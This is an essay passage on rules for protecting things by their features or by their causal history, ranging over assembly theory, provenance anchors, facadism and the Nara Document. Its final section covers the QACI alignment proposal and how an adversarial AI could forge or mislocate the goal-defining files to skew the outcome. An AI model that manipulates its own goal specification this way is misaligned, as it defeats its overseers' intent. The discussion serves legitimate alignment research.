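A second group of critics, including Hector Zenil, argues that the index is an old idea under a new name. Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, place it in the same family as ZIP, which also saves space by reusing repeated pieces. Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2024), in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*, compared the index with standard compression methods on the 2021 data. Across 99 molecules, the index had a correlation of 0.87 with the compressed size under LZW, one of these methods. They also found that simple compression methods separated living from non-living samples at least as well as the index did.

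Kempes and colleagues replied with counterexamples. The strings "zbzbzc" and "zzzbbc" contain the same number of each letter, so they have the same Shannon entropy, but their assembly indices are 4 and 5, respectively. The proponents also argued that size inflates the correlations, because larger objects score higher on almost any measure of complexity. When they shuffled the letters of one 16-letter string 10,000 times, the correlation between the index and LZW was only 0.25. The low correlation supports their point about size, but they tested arbitrary strings, so it doesn't show how closely the two measures agree for real molecules of equal size.

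*Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (Masierak, 2026) has since settled much of the mathematical dispute. It proves that the index of a string equals the number of joining rules in the smallest grammar that generates it. A grammar here is a list of rules, such as "X stands for ab", from which a computer can rebuild the string. Finding the smallest grammar is a known problem in data compression and is NP-complete. ZIP and LZW run quickly, so they can't always find the index unless P equals NP. The critics were right that the index of a string is a form of compression, but wrong to equate it with ZIP or entropy. Siebert and colleagues accept the link with grammars and use it to estimate indices that would take too long to calculate exactly.

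The assembly index is high for noise, as is the size of a compressed file. Kempes and colleagues expect a polymer (a chain molecule) whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number *e* to have an index close to that of a random polymer of the same length. Requiring a high copy number keeps ordinary noise from counting as a sign of life, but this safeguard fails if someone copies the noise.

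### Which parts and which joins

Walker and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's index would change if the basic parts were atoms or quarks instead of bonds. Even with the same parts, the result can depend on the method of calculation. The vanarsite cluster has an index of 16 by the upper-bound method and 11 by the exact one. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the threshold would also drop, to 13 or 14, under the exact method, so comparing an index from one method with a threshold from the other could give the wrong answer.

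Proponents argue that measurement limits the choice of basic parts. Bonds are a sensible unit because a spectrometer breaks molecules at their bonds, and infrared and magnetic-resonance measurements give similar values for the index. This is a good answer for organic molecules, but no instrument determines whether the basic parts of a fen should be bonds, genes, cells or plants, so whoever writes the rule would have to decide.

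The philosopher and biologist Jaeger (2024) argues in *Assembly Theory* that the theory can show that something has biased what gets made, but not whether natural selection was responsible. The bias could also come from differences in reaction rates, from self-organisation of the kind that forms hurricanes, or from a cause that the model left out. Kempes and colleagues answer that they use "selection" in a broad sense that includes differences in reaction rates, and that nobody has found a lifeless environment that makes arbitrarily complex objects. This is a reasonable defence of a test for life, but by defining selection so broadly they concede that the score does not identify the process responsible.

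### Replacing a fen with a speck of medicine

Suppose an authority tries to protect a fen by requiring that it contain molecules with an assembly index above 15, in more than 10,000 identical copies. A developer could drain and pave the fen and still comply by leaving behind a millionth of a gram of Taxol, a cancer drug first found in yew trees. Marshall and colleagues use a path length of 30 for Taxol, and that amount contains about 700 trillion molecules.

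The rule works here as a test for life, because living things made the drug. *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* describes many pharmaceuticals as "technosignatures" for this reason. But the fen's own plants and animals, which the authority wanted to protect, are gone.

Setting a minimum for Assembly would not help much. Suppose 1 percent of the molecules in a fen sample have an index of 20, each kind in many copies, and the rest are simple. The score is about $0.01\times e^{20}$, or 4.9 million. A sample of simple molecules with one Taxol molecule in every two million scores slightly more, at $e^{30}/2{,}000{,}000$, or 5.3 million. Because the formula divides by the total number of objects, removing nine tenths of every kind of molecule would hardly change the score.

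The developer might not even need the Taxol, because the dead plants of a drained fen might satisfy the rule for a very long time. Marshall and colleagues detected molecules made by organisms in material about 14 million years old.

Another problem is that the formula, if applied to whole animals, would count identical plastic newts from a factory but not real ones. No two real newts are exactly alike, so each has a copy number of 1 and contributes nothing. The authority could use a less precise test that treats all newts as copies of one another, but realistic plastic newts might pass that too.

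A better rule would use the *joint assembly index*, which Siebert and colleagues define as the fewest joins needed to make every object in a set. A fen's many kinds of molecule would need far more joins than Taxol alone. But copied noise can raise this score as well. Suppose the developer orders a strand of DNA with a random sequence of 10,000 bases, and the rule treats the four bases as the basic parts. Each join combines two pieces from those already available, so 900 joins can produce at most

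$$904^{1800}\approx2^{17{,}700}$$

different strands, out of $4^{10{,}000}=2^{20{,}000}$ possible sequences. Almost every random strand therefore needs more than 900 joins. Enzymes can then make billions of copies, and the developer can add longer strands if the minimum is higher.

The authority could restrict the rule to the kinds of molecule that the original fen produced, but a factory could make some of those too. The index depends only on the shortest path that could have produced an object, even if the object formed another way. Kempes and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a scientist with an alien sample can't know how it formed. But Taxol from a yew and Taxol from a laboratory have the same index, so an authority that wants to keep the yews alive would need a record of where the molecules came from.

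## Defining what is protected by its causal history

A rule could protect the yews by naming them instead of testing for their molecules. It could cover the yews that stood in a particular wood on 1 June 2025 and the trees that grow there from their seed. Neither taxol from a factory nor a yew from a garden centre would count. Such a rule uses a *provenance anchor*, which defines the protected thing by its causal history instead of its present features.

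### Reference by causal contact

Many philosophers once held that a name refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke attacked this theory in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose he had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. The description would then fit Schmidt, but people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel. Kripke's explanation is that someone gave Gödel the name in an "initial baptism", and each later speaker learned it from an earlier one and meant the same man by it.

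Kripke also argued that a thing could not have had a different origin. The owner of a wooden table could have painted it another colour, but a carpenter who started with a different block of wood would have made a different table, however similar it looked.

Hilary Putnam made a related argument about kinds of thing in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. Nobody in 1750 could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that "water", as people on Earth used the word then, still referred only to things with the same underlying nature as the samples they had been calling water, and so did not refer to XYZ.

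Putnam's account starts from real samples but then relies on likeness to them, so water made in a laboratory counts as water. If "newt" works the same way, a laboratory could build a newt with the right genes and no newt ancestors.

In a comment on *The formal goal is a pointer*, a post about specifying goals for AI, a reader defends the older theory. People who can't define gold can still describe it as the yellow metal that chemists call "gold", and "the contents of the box I see in front of me" identifies something the speaker has never seen. A conservation authority does not have to settle this dispute. "The yews that stood here on 1 June 2025" is a description, but it includes a place and a date, and nobody can change afterwards which trees stood there.

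Pointing at something also doesn't fully specify what is meant, a difficulty the philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called the *qua problem*. Someone who points at a pond and says "protect that" might mean the water, the newts or the plot of land. Specifying which one requires a description, which an attacker can exploit.

### Species as individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed in 1974 that a species is an individual, not a class, and the philosopher David Hull developed the idea over the next few years. Gold is a class because any atom with 79 protons belongs to it, wherever and whenever it formed. A species has a beginning, a location and an end, and its organisms are parts of it, much as cells are parts of a body. Hull concluded that if a species exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved today, it would be a new species, because it would have a different origin.

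This view explains why a lookalike cannot bring back an extinct species, and so why it was a mistake to call the edited wolves dire wolves. Some all-female lizard species, however, descend from a cross between two other species. Philip Kitcher objected in 1984 that if such a species died out and the same cross happened again, biologists might well say that the species had come back.

Hull and Ghiselin were describing how evolutionary biology uses the word "species", and their thesis doesn't establish that species deserve protection. It also has an unwelcome consequence for a conservation rule, because if a species is an individual, it can lose most of its parts and still exist, so a species with a single living member has not yet ended.

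### Fakes in nature and art

In "Faking Nature" (1982), the Australian philosopher Robert Elliot argued that origin can be part of what makes a place valuable. He considered companies that want to mine coastal dunes and promise to restore them afterwards. Even if no visitor could detect the restoration, Elliot thought something of value would be missing, because the new dunes would lack the old ones' unbroken connection with a natural past. He compared the restored dunes to a perfect copy of a Vermeer painting. He still preferred a restored dune to a ruined one.

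One reply to Elliot is that a restored dune, unlike a forgery, need not deceive anyone. Another is that his argument persuades only those who already value naturalness. But history also matters for a reason that doesn't depend on his view of value. A fen that has developed over thousands of years contains fungi, buried seeds and relationships between species that no survey lists, and a builder can copy only what someone has recorded. The fen's history is therefore evidence of valuable features that nobody has thought to measure.

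In *Languages of Art* (1968), Goodman, the inventor of "grue", gave a similar reason to care about forgery. He argued that even if nobody can see any difference between a Rembrandt and a copy hanging beside it, knowing which is which matters because it tells viewers that there may be a difference they could learn to see. Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers deceived experts in the 1930s, but people could easily tell them from real Vermeers once they knew the forgeries as a group.

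Goodman called an art *autographic* if even an exact duplicate of a work does not count as genuine, as in painting. Music is *allographic*, because any performance that follows the score is a genuine performance of the work. Etching is autographic even though a work can exist in many copies, since every impression from the artist's plate is an original and a photograph of one is not. A provenance anchor treats fens and newts like etchings, in that there can be many of them but each has to come from the right source by the right process.

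### Building the anchor

A provenance anchor for the square kilometre of fen needs four components:

1. A dated inventory. On 1 June 2025 surveyors map the site, measure the depth of the peat and the height of the water, estimate the size of each population and take DNA samples.
2. A relation of continuity. Plants and animals count if they descend from those in the inventory by ordinary reproduction, or if they arrive from neighbouring wild populations without help. Peat counts if nobody has dug it up.
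3. A required degree of likeness or function. The ground stays wet, peat keeps forming, and each population replaces itself, the test that the upper Columbia steelhead failed.
4. A record that outsiders can check against the site.

In symbols, let $I$ be the inventory, let an arrow stand for one permitted step of continuity, and let $F$ be the test of likeness or function. Something $x$ counts at a later date if $F(x)$ holds and there is a chain

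$$x_0\to x_1\to\dots\to x_n=x,\qquad x_0\in I.$$

The causal chain for an arrival from outside starts in the neighbouring wild population, so the inventory must list those populations too. The authority then sets a minimum for how much of each listed thing must count.

| Candidate | Permitted history? | Passes the test of function? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tiles in place of the fen | no | no | no |
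| Replica fen made with nursery plants | no | perhaps | no |
| Sedge in a freezer | yes | no | no |
| Ash from burned sedge | no | no | no |
| New sedge from the fen's own seed | yes | yes | yes |

The anchor also blocks splitting. Suppose the newts die and a registrar divides the pond's common frog into two species. The inventory still lists a newt population with a place and a date, and the renamed frogs can't replace it because they have no newt ancestors. Noise and encrypted files also fail because they lack the required history, and their complexity scores, however high, no longer count.

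### One survivor

If the minimum is missing or too low, an owner can keep a single plant and destroy the rest. John Medley Wood found the only known wild plant of Wood's cycad, a male, in South Africa in 1895. Many botanical gardens now have one, but all are clones of that male, and no one has found a female. On Hull's view the species still exists, although it can no longer produce seed of its own.

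A cell line preserves even less of the original organism. Cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour have been dividing in laboratories since 1951, the year she died. They descend from her body in an unbroken line, but nobody would say she is still alive. The test of function excludes a newt cell line because its cells don't breed in ponds as newts do.

A minimum for genetic diversity alone would be a weak repair. When a population shrinks to $N$ randomly breeding animals for one generation, the expected share of its *heterozygosity* (the chance that two copies of a gene drawn from the population differ) that remains is

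$$1-\frac{1}{2N}.$$

Ten newts would keep 95 percent. The authority therefore needs minimum numbers and a minimum area as well.

Wild populations rise and fall, so a minimum number could put a careful owner in breach after a dry spring. If the authority instead required the average over the past ten years to be at least half of the starting population, an owner whose newts had always been at their starting level could kill them all and remain within the rule for five years. A second rule against deliberate killing would close this gap, but somebody would have to prove why the newts died.

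### Ash and archives

A definition that requires only a causal connection to the original is too permissive, because everything has causal descendants of some kind. It would accept the ash of a burned forest, which comes from the trees, and the archive that satisfied the depth-based supercontroller, which came from human history. The definition can exclude both by listing the permitted processes, such as growth and reproduction, and omitting burning and recording.

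Fire shows why this list is hard to write. Some lodgepole pines hold their seeds in cones that open in the heat of a fire, so a natural stand can burn down and grow back from its own seed. If the anchor treated a burned stand as lost, managers would have to suppress every fire, and the forest would lose a process it depends on. But if burned land still counts as forest for 20 years while the seedlings grow, a developer can burn down a stand and the loss won't be recorded until those years are up. An authority can require undisturbed soil and early seedlings from the old trees, but it also has to investigate how each fire started.

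If a laboratory someday builds a living sedge from an archived DNA sequence, its features will come from the original fen, but through a computer file. Counting such a sedge would tempt owners to drain the fen now and promise to rebuild it later, but refusing to count it could rule out the only way to restore a species that is already gone. A reasonable compromise is to permit the work but give the owner no credit for it until living plants meet the same tests as the rest of the fen.

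### Gradual replacement

In the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, a ship's owners replace every plank, one at a time, and the question is whether it is still the same ship. The owner of a native forest can replace its trees in the same gradual way. Suppose inspectors compare the trees each year with the previous year's list and accept a change of 2 percent. Every year the owner replaces 2 percent of the standing trees with eucalyptus, spread evenly over the original trees and earlier replacements. After 50 years only $0.98^{50}$, or 36 percent, of the original trees are left, and after 100 years only 13 percent, although the owner has passed every inspection.

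Inspectors should therefore compare the forest with the first inventory. They can't require the original trees to survive, because in many tropical forests 1 to 2 percent of trees die naturally each year, but they can check whether each new tree descends from the original ones. This test rules out eucalyptus, but a manager could still plant only seedlings from the straightest local trees and slowly turn the forest into a timber crop. To prevent that, the authority has to limit planting as well.

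A likeness test can also be too strict. Left alone, many fens fill up with peat and turn into wet woodland as willow and alder move in. Conservation workers in England mow some fens to stop this. If the anchor requires the site to keep resembling the fen of 2025, it forbids a natural change and commits the authority to mowing forever. If it permits woodland, an owner can dig a small drain, speed up the change and call the result natural. The authority could specify the causes instead of the plants, by banning drains and requiring a natural water supply, and accept whatever grows. This choice fits Elliot's emphasis on natural processes, but the sundews would disappear under the willows. The authority has to decide whether to protect the sundews or the process when it writes the anchor, because no likeness test can settle that question.

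### Forged records

A history is harder to inspect than a species count because most of the events in it can no longer be observed. In the 1980s and 1990s, John Drewe sold paintings that John Myatt had made in the style of modern masters. Drewe gave them false histories by planting forged documents in the archives of British museums, where later researchers found them. Buyers accepted the paintings as genuine partly because they trusted the archival records more than the paintings themselves.

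A landowner could similarly add nursery plants to an old inventory. The authority can make this difficult by publishing a cryptographic hash of the inventory on the day surveyors finish it. If anyone later changes a single entry, the file will no longer match the hash. But a match proves only that the file hasn't changed since that date, so it wouldn't expose a survey that was false to begin with.

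The inventory therefore has to refer to physical evidence that is hard to fake, such as tree rings, layers of pollen in the peat and DNA samples held in independent laboratories. Inspectors should also choose which plots to check only after the owner has submitted the record. If the records for one plot in ten are false, checking 30 random plots has a probability of $1-0.9^{30}$, or 96 percent, of finding at least one of them. If only one in a hundred is false, the probability is 26 percent.

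Strict demands for evidence do the most harm where records are poor. A forest that nobody has surveyed may be older and richer than one with complete records, but a rule that protected only documented history would allow the unsurveyed forest to be felled.

### Keeping only the façade

The inventory is itself a description, so an owner can comply with its wording while destroying most of what people wanted to protect. In 1988, for example, New York designated the exterior of the Hearst building on Eighth Avenue as a landmark, but not the interior, which the city designates separately. The Landmarks Preservation Commission's *Hearst Magazine Building* (1988) dates the building to 1927–28. According to the Danish Architecture Center's *Hearst Tower*, the architect Norman Foster gutted it and kept its stone shell around the base of a 42-storey tower.

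The building's place, date and outer walls match the designation, but the floors and rooms are gone. The case is mild, because William Randolph Hearst had expected the six-storey block to become the base of a tower, and nobody hid what was happening. It still shows how much an owner can remove when the inventory describes only a building's surface.

The architect's choice was not unusual. The Finnish Architectural Review (2022) complains that developers have noticed the land available behind old brick fronts in desirable districts. Owners there can easily get permission to demolish the building behind a protected façade. András Román, of the Hungarian branch of the International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS), describes a growing town of single-storey houses where a rule required owners to keep only the façades. Some owners placed a one-storey façade in front of the wall of a new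 two-storey building. The rule preserved the façades but not the low townscape that made them worth preserving.

In 2003, ICOMOS adopted the principle that a building's value lies in "the integrity of all its components" as well as its appearance, and that removing the inner structure to keep only the façade does not meet conservation criteria (quoted in Plevoets, 2021). Plevoets adds that several renowned renovation projects nevertheless kept little more than a façade.

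The obvious fix is to list the frame, floors, roof and important rooms in the inventory. A case in Chicago illustrates the problem. The city made the Farwell Building a landmark in 2004, and Chicago Landmarks' *Farwell Building* mentions its mansard roof, carved limestone and iron balconies. A developer then proposed to remove the limestone front, demolish the rest of the 11-storey building and attach the front to a new one. YoChicago reported that six storeys behind the front would be parking.

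The city's landmarks commission rejected the plan and then changed its mind. By then the original framing had corroded and metal pins were holding the front together, according to Adweek's *Facadism Redux*, and the commission saw no other way to save it. The critic Becker (2007) had warned before the first vote that approval would leave all but a handful of Chicago's finest buildings open to demolition.

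If a building's frame is failing, a rule that the whole building must be kept or none of it may result in none of it being kept. But if decay is enough to justify demolishing everything except the front, an owner can get permission by neglecting repairs. A legal duty to maintain the building from the day of its designation would remove much of this incentive, though the owner or the public would have to pay for the upkeep.

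A city can also act too late to protect more than a building's front. WTTW's *McGraw-Hill Building* (2019) describes another Chicago building that a developer planned to demolish until the city made it a landmark in 1997. Its front dates from 1929, but the shopping mall and hotel behind it are much newer.

### Authenticity in the Nara Document

ICOMOS's *The NARA document on authenticity* (1994) gives a conservationist account of what makes an old building genuine. Forty-five participants at a conference in Nara, Japan, drafted it that November to guide decisions about the World Heritage List. It includes form, materials, use, techniques, location and "spirit and feeling" among the things that may bear on authenticity, and says that no fixed criteria can settle the question for every culture.

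The Inner Shrine at Ise, in Japan, is a good test because carpenters have rebuilt it about every 20 years since the seventh century, with some interruptions, alternating between two neighbouring plots. The table applies five of the document's aspects to Ise and the Hearst building.

| Aspect | Hearst building | Ise shrine |
|---|---|---|
| Form and design | old exterior, new interior and tower | same design |
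| Materials | old stone shell, otherwise new | mostly new timber |
| Use | publisher's offices | shrine |
| Techniques | modern construction behind the shell | traditional carpentry |
| Location | same site | neighbouring plot |

An anchor that required original materials would reject the shrine at Ise and accept the Hearst shell. Most people familiar with Ise would think that a mistake, because the rebuilding is part of what the shrine's community has preserved. The Nara Document avoids this mistake by calling for each place to be judged within its own culture, which lets each culture choose the relation of continuity that the anchor uses.

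This flexibility helps an honest judge, but it also lets a dishonest one pick whichever criterion suits. A developer who has kept only the façade can appeal to form, and one who has replaced every beam can appeal to techniques. The document's best protection against this is in an appendix, where Herb Stovel, one of its two editors, suggests broad agreement about a site's values and clear documentation of what makes it authentic, to guide later monitoring. Settling these criteria before anyone applies for a permit would block most opportunistic appeals. Stovel also wants assessments to change as values change, so an authority would need a way to revise the criteria independently of any pending application.

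According to the document, any judgement of authenticity depends partly on how credible the sources of information are. This approach therefore relies on records, as a provenance anchor does, and a convincing forger could defeat either one.

### Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the AI safety group Orthogonal, has tried to use a place in history to define the goal of a very powerful AI. The proposal, called the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), picks out a particular person at a particular time and bases the goal on what that person would have answered to a question, rather than on a description of human values.

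In Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a computer generates a random file of several gigabytes, the *question*, before anyone launches the AI. A person reads it straight away and has about a week to produce a second file, the *answer*. The AI's goal refers to an imagined version of the same week in which the first file contained a real request instead of random data, such as "please return a good scoring function over actions". The person's answer in that version is a mathematical rule for scoring actions, and the AI looks for the action with the highest score. The person can also pass notes to further imagined versions of the week, to get more time to think.

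The random file has to single out one computer in one of the many possible worlds that the AI's goal covers. The chance that $n$ random bits elsewhere match an $n$-bit file is $2^{-n}$. A one-gigabyte file has 8 billion bits, so even a search through $10^{100}$ random places would almost certainly find no match.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, use two programs to locate the file. One program, $f$, takes a complete description $w$ of the world at some moment and separates the file $q$ from everything else, $\tau$. The other, $g$, puts the world back together with a different file $q'$ of the same length:

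$$f(w)=(q,\tau),\qquad g(q',\tau)=w'.$$

Applying $f$ to the new world $w'$ must give back $q'$. Many pairs of programs can do this, so each pair gets a weight. A pair gets more weight if its programs are short and fast, and if its altered world shares more of its past with the real one. A program could contain a copy of the file instead of finding it in the world, but it would then be billions of bits long, and its pair would have almost no weight.

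Orthogonal argues that this is easier than telling an AI to maximise diamonds, because nobody has to define a diamond in terms of fundamental physics. The approach is one way to avoid de Blanc's problem, although the two programs still have to find a computer file in whatever physics turns out to be true.

Several objections concern matches in the wrong place. A post titled *QACI* divides these into "naive" and adversarial mislocations. A naive one might arise because the same file is on a disk, in memory and on a screen. Changing only the copy on the disk, after the person has read the file from memory, would not affect the answer. Leake hopes that such errors will act as noise, since the AI averages the scoring rules from all possible locations.

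Adversarial matches are worse than noise. Suppose the correct location has 60 percent of the weight and its rule scores action A at 0.6 and action B at 0.5. If the other 40 percent is noise that scores both actions at 0.5, A wins by 0.56 to 0.50. If an adversary controls that 40 percent and scores A at 0 and B at 1, B wins by 0.70 to 0.36. Leake and Persson consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule that resists threats, but have not settled on one.

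An adversarial AI could fill the future with fake questions and answers. Leake and Persson give more weight to matches close in time to the expected event, and attach to each answer a signature that would take more computation than the AI can do. They also add two large "observation" files, which might include a copy of Wikipedia. One is created before the question and the other between the question and the launch, and the question has to come before the second file. The *QACI* post proposes looking only at intervals before the first instance of the AI. These rules use causal order as a defence, since a later forger's copy of the file can't predate the original.

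Definitions based on causal history work less well against forgers who don't live in our future. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses a related worry about predictions that weigh all computable worlds by their simplicity. The inhabitants of one simple world might simulate other worlds to influence whoever makes such predictions. The post offers some support for the argument but also many reservations.

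Quantum physics may weaken the marker further. On the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum random generator produces every possible file in some branch of the universe. The person's generator and an alien's generator each produce this particular file with weight $2^{-n}$. This factor cancels when the two are compared, so making the file longer doesn't help. The comparison depends instead on the total weight of the aliens' generators relative to the person's. Leake lists the possibility of such forgeries as an open problem and asks for help from people who know more physics.

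Other objections don't concern location. One is that nobody could compute the imagined week exactly. *The formal goal is a pointer* replies that a capable AI could make good guesses about it, much as people reason about events they can't simulate. A commenter there also doubts that one person's reflection is a safe guide to what everyone values.

Even if QACI found the right week, that alone would not protect a fen. The AI can't tamper with a past event because nothing done later can change it, but draining the fen later would not change the fen of 1 June 2025 either. The fen would survive only if the person asked for that in their answer, and they would have to specify which changes it could undergo and still count as the same fen.
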